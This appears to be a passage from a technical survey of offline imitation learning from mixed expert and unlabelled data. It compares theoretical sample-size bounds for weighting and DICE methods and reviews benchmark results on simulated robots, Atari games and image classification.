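Li and colleagues use this determinism in their guarantees. Their setting has $H$ steps, rewards between 0 and 1, a finite set of states $S$, and a policy with a separate table for each step. Each recorded trajectory comes from the expert with probability $\eta$ and from another policy $\pi^\beta$ otherwise. The expected numbers of expert and other trajectories are $N_E$ and $N_S$, and $N$ is their sum.

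With expert data alone, the imitation gap is of order $|S|H^2/N_E$. The cloned policy errs only in states missing from the demonstrations, and one mistake lowers the return by at most $H$. The gap is therefore at most $H$ times the sum, over steps, of the probability that the expert reaches a missing state. A state that the expert visits with probability $p$ at some step is missing from all $N_E$ demonstrations at that step with probability $(1-p)^{N_E}$, so it adds $p(1-p)^{N_E}$ to the sum. This is at most $4/(9N_E)$ for every $p$, because $(1-p)^{N_E}$ shrinks quickly as $p$ grows. Summing this bound over $|S|$ states and $H$ steps and multiplying by $H$ gives $4|S|H^2/(9N_E)$.

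This matches the earlier worst-case limit for methods that use only expert data, but the bound is large when there are few demonstrations. The gap can never exceed $H$, so with 100 states and 1,000 steps the bound is uninformative until there are about 44,000 demonstrations.

**Unweighted pooling.** The gap is of order

$$(1-\eta)\big(V(\pi^E)-V(\pi^\beta)\big)+\frac{|S|H^2\log N}{N},$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward. The first term is the loss that remains with unlimited data, derived in the first section, and the second is the clone's sampling error. The logarithm appears because the policy behind the pooled data is random even though the expert is not.

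The first term is unavoidable on the task that Li and colleagues constructed, in which $\pi^\beta$ always takes a bad action. The proof is more complicated when $\eta$ is small, because a random guess among few actions does better than the clone in states missing from the data. With at least $|S|\log2$ trajectories, guessing can recover at most half of the loss.

Pooling the unlabelled data with the demonstrations does harm only through wrong actions in states that the expert visits. In an earlier version of the work, Li and colleagues proved that if $\pi^\beta$ never visits the expert's states, pooling does as well as cloning the demonstrations alone, at rate $|S|H^2/N_E$. If $\pi^\beta$ is the expert, every trajectory is an expert demonstration and the rate is $|S|H^2/N$. Data logged late in a successful training run are close to this second case, which explains why plain pooling can work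 well on them.

**Weighted pooling.** For ISW-BC the gap is of order

$$\frac{|S|H^2}{N_E+N_S/\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the largest ratio, over steps and states, between how often the expert and $\pi^\beta$ produce the expert's action there. The proof has three steps.

1. The margin condition on the features ensures that some threshold $\delta$ keeps every expert-like pair and discards all others. The policy is then right in every state where the pool contains the expert's action, whoever took it.
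2. The gap is therefore at most $H$ times the sum, over steps, of the probability that the expert reaches a state whose right action is missing from the pool.
3. The pool contains each of these pairs at least $\eta+(1-\eta)/\mu$ times as often as the expert produces it. The inequality $p(1-p)^N\le4/(9N)$, now applied to the pool, gives $4|S|H^2/(9(N_E+N_S/\mu))$.

With one demonstration, 100 other trajectories and $\mu=4$, the data count as $1+100/4=26$ demonstrations. The formula is the same as the lower bound on the effective sample size, though variance does not appear in the proof.

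The result also covers damaged recordings. Suppose the other trajectories all come from the expert, but only a fraction $\eta'$ of them have the correct actions, because a fault replaced the actions in the rest with random ones. The count becomes $N_E+\eta'N_S$, which is 11 for the robot dataset with one labelled trajectory, ten clean unlabelled ones and five with random actions.

The count of 26 needs two qualifications. First, the coefficient $\mu$ can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If a controller takes the expert's action with probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps and cannot return once it leaves the expert's path, the ratio at the last step is about 38,000. A hundred of its logs then count as 0.003 of a demonstration. Second, the proof would also work with a separate ratio for each step, which gives a tighter bound because the logs cover the early steps well. With one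 demonstration and 100 such logs, this bound would be a little over half the bound for cloning the demonstration.

The other problem is that the bound has no term for error in estimating the weights. With $N_E=1$, the classifier has to separate good pairs from bad ones using a single demonstration, and the margin condition assumes that it succeeds. The scarcity of expert data dominated the calculation for a general classifier, but this bound relies on an assumption about the features to deal with it.

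### What an analysis of whole episodes changes

The factor $H^2$ in these bounds comes partly from a choice in the setup. Foster and colleagues compare whole episodes instead of single steps in their analysis of cloning. A short argument gives the result for a deterministic expert and a finite class $\Pi$ of deterministic policies that contains the expert's.

Let $p_\pi$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert somewhere in an expert episode. Cloning returns a policy that agrees with all $N_E$ demonstrations, because at least one such policy exists. A given policy survives this test with probability $(1-p_\pi)^{N_E}\le e^{-p_\pi N_E}$. Adding up over the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every surviving policy has $p_\pi\le\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N_E$. A policy that never disagrees earns what the expert earns, so if the total reward lies between 0 and $R$, the gap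 is at most

$$\frac{R\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N_E}.$$

For a policy with a separate table for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ is $H|S|\log|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With $R=H$, and leaving out the term in $\delta$, the bound is then $|S|H^2\log|A|/N_E$, which is Li and colleagues' rate with an extra factor of $\log|A|$. One of the two factors of $H$ comes from learning a separate table for each step. If the policy uses the same table at every step, $\log|\Pi|$ is $|S|\log|A|$ and the bound grows linearly in $H$, as mentioned in the first section.

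The difference is large for function classes. Li and colleagues give a version of their cloning bound for a general finite policy class, which is of order $H^2\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|HN_E)/N_E}$. For a million policies, 100 steps and 1,000 demonstrations, this is about 1,600, although the gap cannot exceed 100. The bound from whole episodes is 1.7. Li and colleagues' bound is looser because it sums TV distances step by step, which adds a factor of $H$, and takes a square root that is unnecessary when the expert is deterministic.

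The same reasoning improves the guarantee for weighted pooling. If the policy is shared across steps, the expert's episode goes wrong only if it passes through a state whose right action is missing from the whole pool. Repeating the proof above with the probability of visiting a state at any time in an episode gives

$$\frac{4|S|H}{9(N_E+N_S/\mu)},$$

with $\mu$ now comparing visits per episode. For a task with 20 states and 1,000 steps, a count of 26 demonstrations limits the loss to about a third of the maximum return. The version with a table per step would need almost 9,000 demonstrations to say anything.

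For a stochastic expert, the rate slows to $1/\sqrt{N_E}$. This matches the three-state world, where the standard error of the cloned probability is $0.3/\sqrt{N_E}$ and the loss in return is proportional to the error.

### Guarantees for DICE methods

The bounds for ISW-BC need no flow constraint. For methods that enforce it, the learner must also estimate how the environment behaves from samples.

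The guarantee that Ma and colleagues give for SMODICE's closed form limits the error in the multiplier at every state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this error is at most the leading coefficient from the previous section times

$$\sqrt{\frac{2|S|}{n}\log\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}.$$

The closed form contains the inverse of a matrix built from the transition probabilities. Estimated probabilities differ from the true ones by about $\sqrt{|S|/n}$, and the difference between two inverses is the difference between the matrices multiplied by both inverses. Ma and colleagues assume that each inverse has size at most $1/((1-\gamma)^2D_{\min})$, where $D_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any state-action pair in the data. Because both inverses appear in the product, the square of this bound is the main factor in the coefficient. The concentration step holds only if $n$ is the number of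 samples of each state-action pair, so the total number of samples must be larger than $n$ by a factor of about $1/D_{\min}$.

In the three-state world, the bound requires about $3\times10^{20}$ samples of each pair to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in the multiplier. One sample of each is actually enough, because the transitions are deterministic. The bound also treats the expert's state distribution as known, so it leaves out the expert samples needed to estimate it.

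### The rate of PRO-RL and its dependence on α

Zhan and colleagues handle large state spaces, at the price of a slower rate. PRO-RL picks the weight function and the multiplier that solve a sampled version of the penalised problem. Hoeffding's inequality over all pairs of functions in the two classes limits the difference between the sampled and true objectives to some $\mathcal{E}$, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The chosen weights $\hat w$ therefore come within $2\mathcal{E}$ of the best objective value. If the penalty function $f$ has curvature at least $M_f$, the objective drops by at least $\frac{\alpha M_f}{2}\mathbb{E}_{d^U}[(w-w^*_\alpha)^2]$ away from its solution $w^*_\alpha$, and so

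$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^U}[(\hat w-w^*_\alpha)^2]}\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{E}}{\alpha M_f}}.$$

The square root of a quantity that shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. Guaranteeing a loss in return of at most $\epsilon$, relative to the solution of the penalised problem, therefore takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ samples, so halving $\epsilon$ takes 16 times as much data.

Competing with the truly optimal policy takes more data. The penalty causes a bias proportional to $\alpha$, while the statistical error is proportional to $1/(\alpha^{1/2}n^{1/4})$, so it grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. Setting $\alpha\approx n^{-1/6}$ balances the two. The loss then shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times the data. Zhan and colleagues also show that any given problem with finitely many states and actions has some positive $\bar\alpha$ below which the penalised solution is exactly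 optimal. Someone who knew $\bar\alpha$ could stop shrinking $\alpha$ there and return to the faster rate.

Imitation can avoid the bias, as DemoDICE does with exact ratios at $\alpha=0$. To fit the theorem's conditions, take $f(w)=\tfrac12w^2$, set $\alpha=1$, and use the expert ratio $w^E=d^E/d^U$ itself as the reward. The penalised objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^U}\big[w\,w^E-\tfrac12w^2\big]=-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d^U}\big[(w-w^E)^2\big]+\text{constant},$$

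and its maximum is the expert's occupancy, with no need for $\alpha$ to shrink. Dividing everything by the largest ratio $W$ puts the reward between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. The theorem's bound passes through the policy's action probabilities, so it covers the true, unobserved reward as well. If the learner knows the ratio exactly, the number of pooled samples is of order $W^4/((1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^4)$, times the logarithm of the class sizes, where $\epsilon$ is now a fraction of the largest possible return. For $W=3.6$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ this is already about two trillion. The guarantee establishes that the requirement is polynomial, but it gives no practical sample size.

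### A penalty that vanishes at the right answer

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, ask whether the slow rate comes from the analysis or from the penalty. Their simplest case has one state, several actions and recorded rewards. Let $v^*$ be the best action's average reward and let $m=\mathbb{E}_{d^U}[w]$, which should equal 1. If the multiplier equals $v^*$, the objective without a penalty is

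$$v^*-m\,\big(v^*-J(\pi_w)\big),$$

where $\pi_w$ is the policy that the weights produce and $J$ is its average reward. The loss of the policy is therefore the shortfall in the objective divided by $m$. Weights that are tiny everywhere have almost no shortfall, however bad their policy is, and sampling noise can make them look best. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a case with two actions in which the unpenalised method loses 1/6 with constant probability, at any sample size. If the learner considers only weights with $m=1$, the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

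The penalty in PRO-RL helps because it keeps $m$ away from zero. With one state, a penalty strength $\alpha$ of about $1/\sqrt n$ gives the $1/\sqrt n$ rate that Zhan and colleagues' analysis did not obtain. With many states, the weights need about the right total in each state. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no choice of $\alpha$ then achieves $1/\sqrt n$ on every problem, because a penalty strong enough to correct the totals also biases the solution.

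Their method, CORAL, uses an augmented Lagrangian, which keeps the multipliers and adds a squared cost for violating the constraint. For sequential problems the added term is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_w}}\Big[\Big(\frac{d_w(s)}{d^{\pi_w}(s)}-1\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $d_w$ is the weighted data and $d^{\pi_w}$ the true occupancy of the resulting policy. It is zero for the correct weights, so it causes no bias. The average runs over the behaviour of a policy that nobody has run, and CORAL removes it with a change of variables like DualDICE's, at the cost of an additional learned function.

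Zhan and colleagues' example against the unpenalised method has one correct and one faulty set of weights. Rashidinejad and colleagues choose data proportions for it that make the mean squared weight 2 for the correct set and 1.5 for the faulty one, so a quadratic penalty favours the faulty set. The augmented term rules that set out because the policy spends half its time in a state with no weight.

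CORAL's bound on the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times the data. The data need to cover only the optimal policy, but the class for the additional function must contain the right member for every candidate weight function, whereas PRO-RL makes two realisability assumptions in total. CORAL's bound also grows faster with the horizon. Ignoring constants, coverage and class sizes, the bound on the loss relative to the optimal policy is of order $n^{-1/2}/(1-\gamma)^5$ for CORAL and $n^{-1/6}/(1-\gamma)^2$ for PRO-RL. At $\gamma=0.9$, this makes CORAL's bound smaller only beyond about a billion samples.

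### Learning the dynamics instead of the weights

Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, instead use the logs to learn a model of the environment, in which the learner can then run policies. They prove that their method, MILO, can imitate the expert when the logs cover the expert's state-action pairs, even if the policy that collected the logs was far worse than the expert and the logs miss much of the state-action space.

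An idealised case shows why this helps. Suppose the learner knows the dynamics and can compute the occupancy of any policy. Let $F$ be a finite set of functions with values between 0 and 1 that contains the true reward. By Hoeffding's inequality, the demonstrations give the expert's average of every function in $F$ to within $e=\sqrt{\log(2|F|/\delta)/(2n_E)}$. The learner picks the policy whose averages are closest to these. The expert's own policy would be within $e$, so the chosen one is within $2e$ of the expert's true averages, and the imitation gap is at most

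$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|F|/\delta)}{2n_E}}.$$

The bound contains one horizon factor and does not include the number of states or the largest ratio. With 1,000 functions, 1,000 independent expert pairs and $\gamma=0.9$, the gap is at most 1.5 out of a possible 10. The classifier needed far more than 1,000 expert pairs.

A learned model adds its own error. By the argument about flow violations in the previous section, the expert's occupancy under the model differs from the true one by at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the model's average error on the expert's pairs. That average is at most $W$ times the average error over the pool, so the bound depends on how well the pool covers the expert. The chosen policy could also exploit the model's errors elsewhere, so the method has to add a penalty wherever there is too little logged data to trust the model.

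This approach makes more use of bad data than weighting does. If a log records a wrong action in a state the expert visits, the log is useless to ISW-BC, but the model can still learn from it what that action does. However, the learner has to predict the next state, which is hard for camera images or for a hand in contact with an object.

### Corrupted recordings and clipped weights

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, give a bound for a dataset in which a share $q$ of the trajectories is corrupt. A small verified set of clean trajectories serves as the expert data. Their classifier scores whole trajectories, and they clip the weights to lie between 0.001 and $C=2$. The bound concerns the log loss on clean data rather than the return. If the loss of a trajectory lies between 0 and $B$, the learned policy's clean loss exceeds the best in the class by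 at most

$$4C\,\mathfrak{R}_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2C^2\log(4/\delta)}{N}}+2B(1+C)^2\delta_c+2B\,E_{\text{clip}},$$

plus any error in the optimisation. Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures the richness of the policy class on $N$ trajectories, $\delta_c$ is the classifier's average error, and $E_{\text{clip}}$ is the average amount by which clipping changes the true weights. The factor $(1+C)^2$ is the conversion from classifier output to ratio, with the clipping limit in place of the largest ratio.

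The bound depends on the share $q$ of corrupt data through the clipping limit $C$, although Pandian and Baheri describe the guarantee as independent of that share. Their description requires $E_{\text{clip}}=0$, so $C$ must be at least $1/(1-q)$, the true weight of a clean trajectory when the corrupt ones look nothing like it. Their limit of 2 covers corruption up to one half, but their experiments go to 80% and beyond. At 80% the true weight is 5, clipping changes the weights by 0.6 on average, and the last term alone is $1.2B$, more than the loss can be. Raising $C$ to 5 removes that term but multiplies the classifier's error by 36 instead of 9.

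The bound depends on the size of the verified set only through $\delta_c$. If the classifier is chosen from a class of 1,000 and the earlier formula applies with trajectories in place of pairs, the third term falls below $B$ only when there are more than 6,000 clean trajectories.

### The guarantees side by side

The horizon column gives the power of $H$ or $1/(1-\gamma)$ in each bound on the loss of return, where the return is a sum over steps and rewards are between 0 and 1. Bounds on other quantities are labelled as such.

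| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Rate | Horizon | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and colleagues | bounded loss | $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]/n}$, on the weighted loss | none | known |
| Finite classifier class | class contains $c^*$, small errors | $\sqrt{(1+W)/n_E}$ | 2 without the flow constraint, 1 with it | estimated |
| Cloning expert data, Li and colleagues | deterministic expert, a table per step | $\lvert S\rvert/N_E$ | 2 | none |
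| Cloning expert data, Foster and colleagues | deterministic expert, shared policy in the class | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N_E$ | 1 | none |
| Unweighted pooling | a table per step | constant $+\ \lvert S\rvert\log N/N$ | 2 on the second term | none |
| ISW-BC | deterministic expert, margin condition, known threshold | $\lvert S\rvert/(N_E+N_S/\mu)$ | 2 | estimated, ranking assumed correct |
| SMODICE | few states, every pair in the data | $1/\sqrt n$ | 4 for the multiplier, 6 for return | expert distribution known, transitions estimated |
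| PRO-RL, penalised target | coverage, realisable weights and multiplier | $n^{-1/4}$ | 2.5 | fitted, reward known |
| PRO-RL, optimal policy | the same as $\alpha$ shrinks | $n^{-1/6}$ | 2 | fitted, reward known |
| CORAL | coverage, realisability for every candidate weight | $n^{-1/2}$ | 5 | fitted, reward known |
| Matching with known dynamics | finite class contains the reward | $1/\sqrt{n_E}$ | 1 | none |
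| Pandian and Baheri | bounded loss, $C\ge1/(1-q)$ | $C/\sqrt N+(1+C)^2\delta_c$, on the log loss | through $B$ | estimated, then clipped |

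## Benchmark results

Researchers usually test these methods on simulated robots. Most use the MuJoCo physics simulator with four robots that must run or hop forward: Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. D4RL supplies recordings for these robots and for two harder domains. In Adroit, a robot hand turns a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball. In FrankaKitchen, a robot arm completes a series of kitchen tasks.

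The expert data are normally a single trajectory. The experimenters make the unlabelled data by mixing more expert trajectories with poor ones, and the learner does not know which are which. After training, they run the policy and convert its total reward $G$ to a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100:

$$\text{score} = 100\times\frac{G(\pi)-G(\text{random})}{G(\pi^E)-G(\text{random})}.$$

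### Weighting against pooling

Li and colleagues trained an expert for each of the four robots by online reinforcement learning and recorded one trajectory from it. They then tried three kinds of unlabelled data:

- **Replay log:** over a million transitions from the expert's own training run.
- **Corrupted actions:** ten clean expert trajectories and five in which random actions replace the recorded ones.
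- **Random trajectories:** ten expert trajectories and ten from a random policy.

The table gives average scores over the four robots, with five random seeds for each.

| Method | Replay log | Corrupted actions | Random trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the expert data alone | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Cloning the pool | 92 | 35 | 51 |
| DemoDICE | 94 | 49 | 83 |
| DWBC | 44 | 62 | 59 |
| ISW-BC | 94 | 69 | 88 |

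Weighting barely improves performance on the replay log. The training runs reached expert level quickly, so most of the log is good, and the loss from pooling is proportional to how far the average trajectory falls short of the expert.

The other two columns show that the location of the bad actions matters more than their number. Pooling does worse on the corrupted pool, where 5 of the 16 trajectories are bad, than on the pool with random trajectories, where 10 of 21 are. The corrupted actions are all in states that the expert visits, so they conflict directly with the right action. A random policy soon drifts into states that the expert doesn't visit, and what the clone learns there does less harm.

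In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible policy, a clone trained on the pooled data earns the pool's average return, which is 52 when 11 of 21 trajectories come from the expert. The measured average of 51 is close to this, but the individual scores vary widely, with 84 on Ant, 2 on HalfCheetah, 95 on Hopper and 23 on Walker2d. Part of the reason is that a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so random trajectories are short and add few samples, while HalfCheetah episodes always run to full length. This doesn't explain the low score on Walker2d, where episodes also end when the robot falls.

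DemoDICE matches ISW-BC on the replay log but trails it by 5 points with random trajectories and by 20 with corrupted actions. The flow constraint may explain the 20-point gap. Li and colleagues replaced the actions after recording, so the next state in a corrupted transition is still the one the expert's real action led to. In the data, a random action therefore appears to lead to the same state as the expert's action. The flow constraint can't help to separate the two, which leaves only the classifier to do so.

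DWBC scores 44 on the replay log, which is surprisingly low because equal weights score 92 there. The cause is probably that DWBC averages over the two datasets separately. With the classifier at its limits, the labelled pairs have a weight of 1.94 and the unlabelled pairs 1.11. The single expert trajectory then gets 64% of the total weight, although it is about a thousandth of the data, and the result is close to cloning that trajectory alone.

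ISW-BC's lead over DWBC on the corrupted data depends heavily on which robots are tested. It is ahead by 32 points on HalfCheetah and 17 on Walker2d, but behind by 19 on Hopper and 4 on Ant. The differences between seeds are small by comparison.

### Atari games and images

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on five Atari games. They took the expert data from the end of a game-playing agent's training log, and four times as many unlabelled frames from slightly earlier in the same log. In a second version, they gave a quarter of the unlabelled frames random actions.

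| Method | Clean log | Random actions in a quarter of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the expert data alone | 32 | 32 |
| Cloning the pool | 50 | 27 |
| DemoDICE | 48 | 31 |
| DWBC | 7 | 16 |
| ISW-BC | 50 | 36 |

As on the robots, pooling is enough when the logged data is good, and weighting helps when some actions are wrong. On the corrupted version, even ISW-BC scores only 4 points higher than training on the expert data alone, so most of the benefit of the extra data is lost.

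These games are also one of the few tests with random transitions, because the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. DemoDICE's loss is biased when it uses a single recorded next state, which could affect its results here. DemoDICE scores 2 points below pooling on the clean log, but this gap is too small to show whether the bias matters, and Li and colleagues had to adapt the method to images themselves.

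The third test is classifying pictures into ten categories, which involves a single decision and no state transitions. The pictures come in six styles, such as sketches and photographs. Each style in turn serves as the expert data, with the other five as unlabelled data. Cloning the expert data alone classifies 84.1% of test pictures correctly, compared with 83.6% for pooling, 84.8% for DWBC and 85.2% for ISW-BC. ISW-BC outperforms cloning the expert data alone in five of the six styles, by at most 2 percentage points. This is a weak test of the method's main purpose because expert data are not scarce, with between 1,700 and 3,900 training pictures per style.

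### Mostly random logs

Yu and colleagues used much worse unlabelled data. For each of the four robots, they mixed expert and random transitions in ratios of about 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and they added three mixtures for each of two Adroit tasks. This gives 22 settings, each run with five seeds. The average scores over all 22 are as follows.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning the expert trajectory | 4 |
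| Cloning the unlabelled data | 10 |
| Cloning with classifier weights | 9 |
| DemoDICE | 40 |
| RelaxDICE | 48 |
| RelaxDICE-DRC | 52 |

RelaxDICE beats DemoDICE in 20 of the 22 settings. Yu and colleagues fixed the regularisation strength at 0.2 for RelaxDICE and 0.05 for DemoDICE in all settings. RelaxDICE's result is easier to trust than RelaxDICE-DRC's, because its performance barely changed with $\alpha$ in their sensitivity test, while they searched over both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for RelaxDICE-DRC.

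The RelaxDICE paper reports an improvement of more than 30% over DemoDICE, but this figure uses the better of the paper's two methods in each setting. RelaxDICE alone improves on DemoDICE by 20%, or by 15% if the worst mixture on Ant is excluded. DemoDICE scores $-5$ in that setting with a confidence interval of $\pm 41$, which suggests that training failed on some seeds.

The third row is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' results. Cloning with classifier weights is essentially ISW-BC, which beat DemoDICE in their tests with random trajectories. In this row it does no better than cloning without weights, and DemoDICE is 31 points ahead. The flow constraint may help when expert behaviour is rare in the logs, because the classifier alone is then unreliable. The classifier could also have been badly tuned for direct use in cloning. Yu and colleagues penalise the gradient of their classifier,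 as Li and colleagues do, so a missing penalty is probably not the cause. Testing both methods with the same classifier would distinguish these explanations.

### Performance falls as the expert ratio grows

The sample-size guarantees require more expert data for a classifier when the largest expert ratio is larger. DemoDICE's HalfCheetah scores in three papers provide a rough check of this. If random behaviour never overlaps the expert's, the expert ratio on expert pairs is one divided by the expert's share of the data.

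| Source | Ratio on expert pairs | DemoDICE on HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1.9 | 67 |
| Yu and colleagues | 6 | 59 |
| Yu and colleagues | 7.7 | 48 |
| Yu and colleagues | 11 | 33 |
| Yu and colleagues | 21 | 11 |
| Chu and colleagues | 51 | near 0 |

The theory leads us to expect this trend, but other things change too. The three papers use different experts and code, and the last row uses a robot with a modified body. A mixture with a higher ratio may also contain fewer hidden expert trajectories, which would hurt any method.

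The last row comes from Chu and colleagues' ablation of AdaptDICE. Without the weight from the source robot, AdaptDICE reduces to DemoDICE on the target robot's data. For Ant and HalfCheetah, these data are one labelled expert trajectory and 101 unlabelled trajectories, 100 of which are random. The table gives raw returns for three of the six tasks, averaged over five seeds.

| | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
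|---|---|---|---|
| Source weights only | 2,039 | 1,048 | $-2$ |
| Target weights only (DemoDICE) | 2,534 | 3,922 | $-2$ |
| AdaptDICE | 2,290 | 3,673 | 4,171 |

With the same recipe, DemoDICE gets a return of about 3,900 on Ant and no return on HalfCheetah. Two robots with the same number of trajectories can therefore be very different tests, and averaging over robots hides this.

AdaptDICE's success on HalfCheetah is also uncertain. Its standard deviation across seeds is 2,659, so a 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 900 to 7,500. On the three robot-arm tasks, AdaptDICE beats both reduced versions. On Hopper and Ant, DemoDICE alone does slightly better, but the differences are within one standard deviation.

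### Hidden demonstrations count like labelled ones

Chu and colleagues also varied the amount of data, in a way that happens to test the rule from Li and colleagues' guarantee that the pool is equivalent to $N_E+N_S/\mu$ demonstrations. If random trajectories contain no expert behaviour, this is the total number of expert trajectories, labelled or hidden.

| Labelled expert | Hidden expert | Random | $N_E+N_S/\mu$ | Ant | HalfCheetah | Block lifting | Door opening |
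|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 3,673 | 4,171 | 39 | 140 |
| 5 | 1 | 100 | 6 | 4,494 | 9,296 | 65 | 162 |
| 1 | 5 | 500 | 6 | 5,038 | 10,106 | 69 | 181 |

The last two rows have the same number of expert trajectories and similar returns. Returns are slightly higher on all four tasks with only one labelled trajectory, so the learner found the four expert trajectories hidden among 500 random ones and used them at least as well as labelled ones. Li and colleagues derived the ISW-BC rule under strong assumptions, so its success here is encouraging. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DemoDICE or of the rule, because AdaptDICE also had 2,400 trajectories from the source robot in every row.

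### Robot hands and labelled failures

*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* compares ContraDICE with other methods on 18 mixtures, each with one labelled expert trajectory. For the four running robots, the unlabelled data consist of an entire D4RL dataset from a random or half-trained policy plus 30 expert trajectories. The Adroit mixtures have 100 expert trajectories and the kitchen ones have a single complete demonstration.

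The table averages the published scores within each domain. Unlike the other methods, ContraDICE also receives 10 or 25 trajectories labelled "bad", so the fair comparison is with ContraDICE-G, a version without them. ReCOIL is an earlier dual method that mixes the unlabelled data into both sides of its objective.

| Method | Running robots (8) | Adroit (8) | Kitchen (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the expert trajectory | 4 | 3 | 2 |
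| Cloning the unlabelled data | 37 | 11 | 44 |
| SMODICE | 45 | 1 | 4 |
| ILID | 67 | 1 | 20 |
| ReCOIL | 54 | 61 | 50 |
| ContraDICE-G | 85 | 84 | 33 |
| ContraDICE | 100 | 99 | 51 |

SMODICE and ILID work on the running robots but fail completely on the robot hand. Both use classifiers that look only at states to find useful data. This may be one reason they fail, because a hand can pass through similar positions whether its fingers are doing the right or the wrong thing, but the experiments don't isolate this cause.

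On the kitchen tasks, plain cloning of the unlabelled data beats SMODICE, ILID and ContraDICE-G. Much of that data shows people completing useful subtasks, so the weights have less bad data to remove, and discarding data does more harm. The same holds for the replay log, though bad weighting does less harm there.

The bad trajectories raise ContraDICE's overall average from 79 to 94. They come from the same recordings as the unlabelled data, so the learner gains only their labels. Ten bad trajectories are enough to reach the best performance. Matching it without bad trajectories takes three to five expert trajectories, and the paper estimates that two to five bad trajectories are worth about one good one.

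With enough expert trajectories, ILID overtakes ContraDICE-G on the running robots. According to the paper, this is because ContraDICE clones from the whole pool and can give poor transitions a high weight, whereas ILID discards every transition that does not lead to an expert state.

Another experiment compares ContraDICE's objective, which replaces an exponential with a tangent line, with the original objective. Training on the original, with the exponent clipped between $-7$ and 7, did worse and failed on some tasks. The tangent-line objective has weaker guarantees, but it was the better choice because it was easier to train on.

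### Expert actions in the wrong proportions

The DrilDICE tests of Seo and colleagues differ in that every recorded action is the expert's and only the mix of states is wrong. Their first test is Four Rooms, a small grid in which an agent walks through four connected rooms to a goal. They resampled the expert's data so that one room, or one action, made up 40% of the samples, and repeated each of the eight settings 50 times. The table shows the setting in which Room 3, originally 8.9% of the data, became 40%.

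| Method | Average score | Average of the worst quarter of episodes | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 88.5 | 55 | 13.9% |
| DemoDICE | 89.7 | 60 | 13.2% |
| Best-case weighting | 94.2 | 77 | 9.6% |
| DrilDICE | 95.0 | 80 | 8.5% |

Best-case weighting uses the same flow constraint as DrilDICE but favours states where the policy already copies the expert well. It still nearly matches DrilDICE, because the flow constraint alone should determine the weights here. DemoDICE should then do equally well, but it is barely better than cloning, which suggests that the fitted weights satisfied the constraint only loosely.

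The constraint leaves much more freedom on the simulated robots. Seo and colleagues split the D4RL expert data for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah into two groups by state or by action, and changed their proportions. Averaged over these 18 settings, DrilDICE scores 57, cloning 29, DemoDICE 25 and best-case weighting 8. (They report 14 wins for DrilDICE in 15 settings in the text, but 17 wins in 18 in the results.) DR-BC, a robust method without the flow constraint, scores 30. The worst-case objective and the constraint therefore both seem necessary when the learner can enforce the constraint only approximately.

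DrilDICE was also tested on data that kept only some time steps of each trajectory, and it led in 11 of 12 such settings. On HalfCheetah, it scored 77 and cloning scored 73 when the sampling favoured the early steps, but no method scored above 6 when the sampling favoured the middle or the end. Reweighting can't make up for data that hardly contain the states in which the robot gets up to speed, because it only changes how much each recorded state counts.

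### No direct measurement of the weight error

The bounds on return depend on the weight error $\varepsilon_w$, but none of the papers in this section reports it. In continuous robot tasks the expert's density is unknown, so the estimated weights can't be compared with the true ratio. Chu and colleagues use a stand-in for the error, although their method needs it. In Four Rooms the ratio is easy to compute exactly, but Seo and colleagues report returns and action errors instead.

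Experimenters could easily estimate $\varepsilon_w$, because they built the mixtures and know where each trajectory came from. In Li and colleagues' data with random trajectories, the true ratio is about $21/11 = 1.9$ on the 11 expert trajectories and about 0 on the 10 random ones, as long as the two rarely overlap. The estimate would be the average distance of the fitted weights from these values. It would also show whether DemoDICE and ISW-BC differ in their weights or only in how well the policy trains on them.

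Even a measured error might not predict the return closely. In a third set of robot tests, on short trajectory segments, Seo and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a policy's action error and its return. The bounds are for the worst case, and on these robots many action errors seem harmless while a few end the episode.

### How far the rankings carry over

Scores can be compared safely only within a paper, because set-ups differ between papers. Cloning one expert trajectory, the simplest baseline, averages 38 on the four running robots in Li and colleagues' tests, 5 in Yu and colleagues' and 4 in the ContraDICE comparison. Li and colleagues trained their own experts, while the others took theirs from D4RL. A score of 60 can therefore be a much smaller achievement in one paper than in another.

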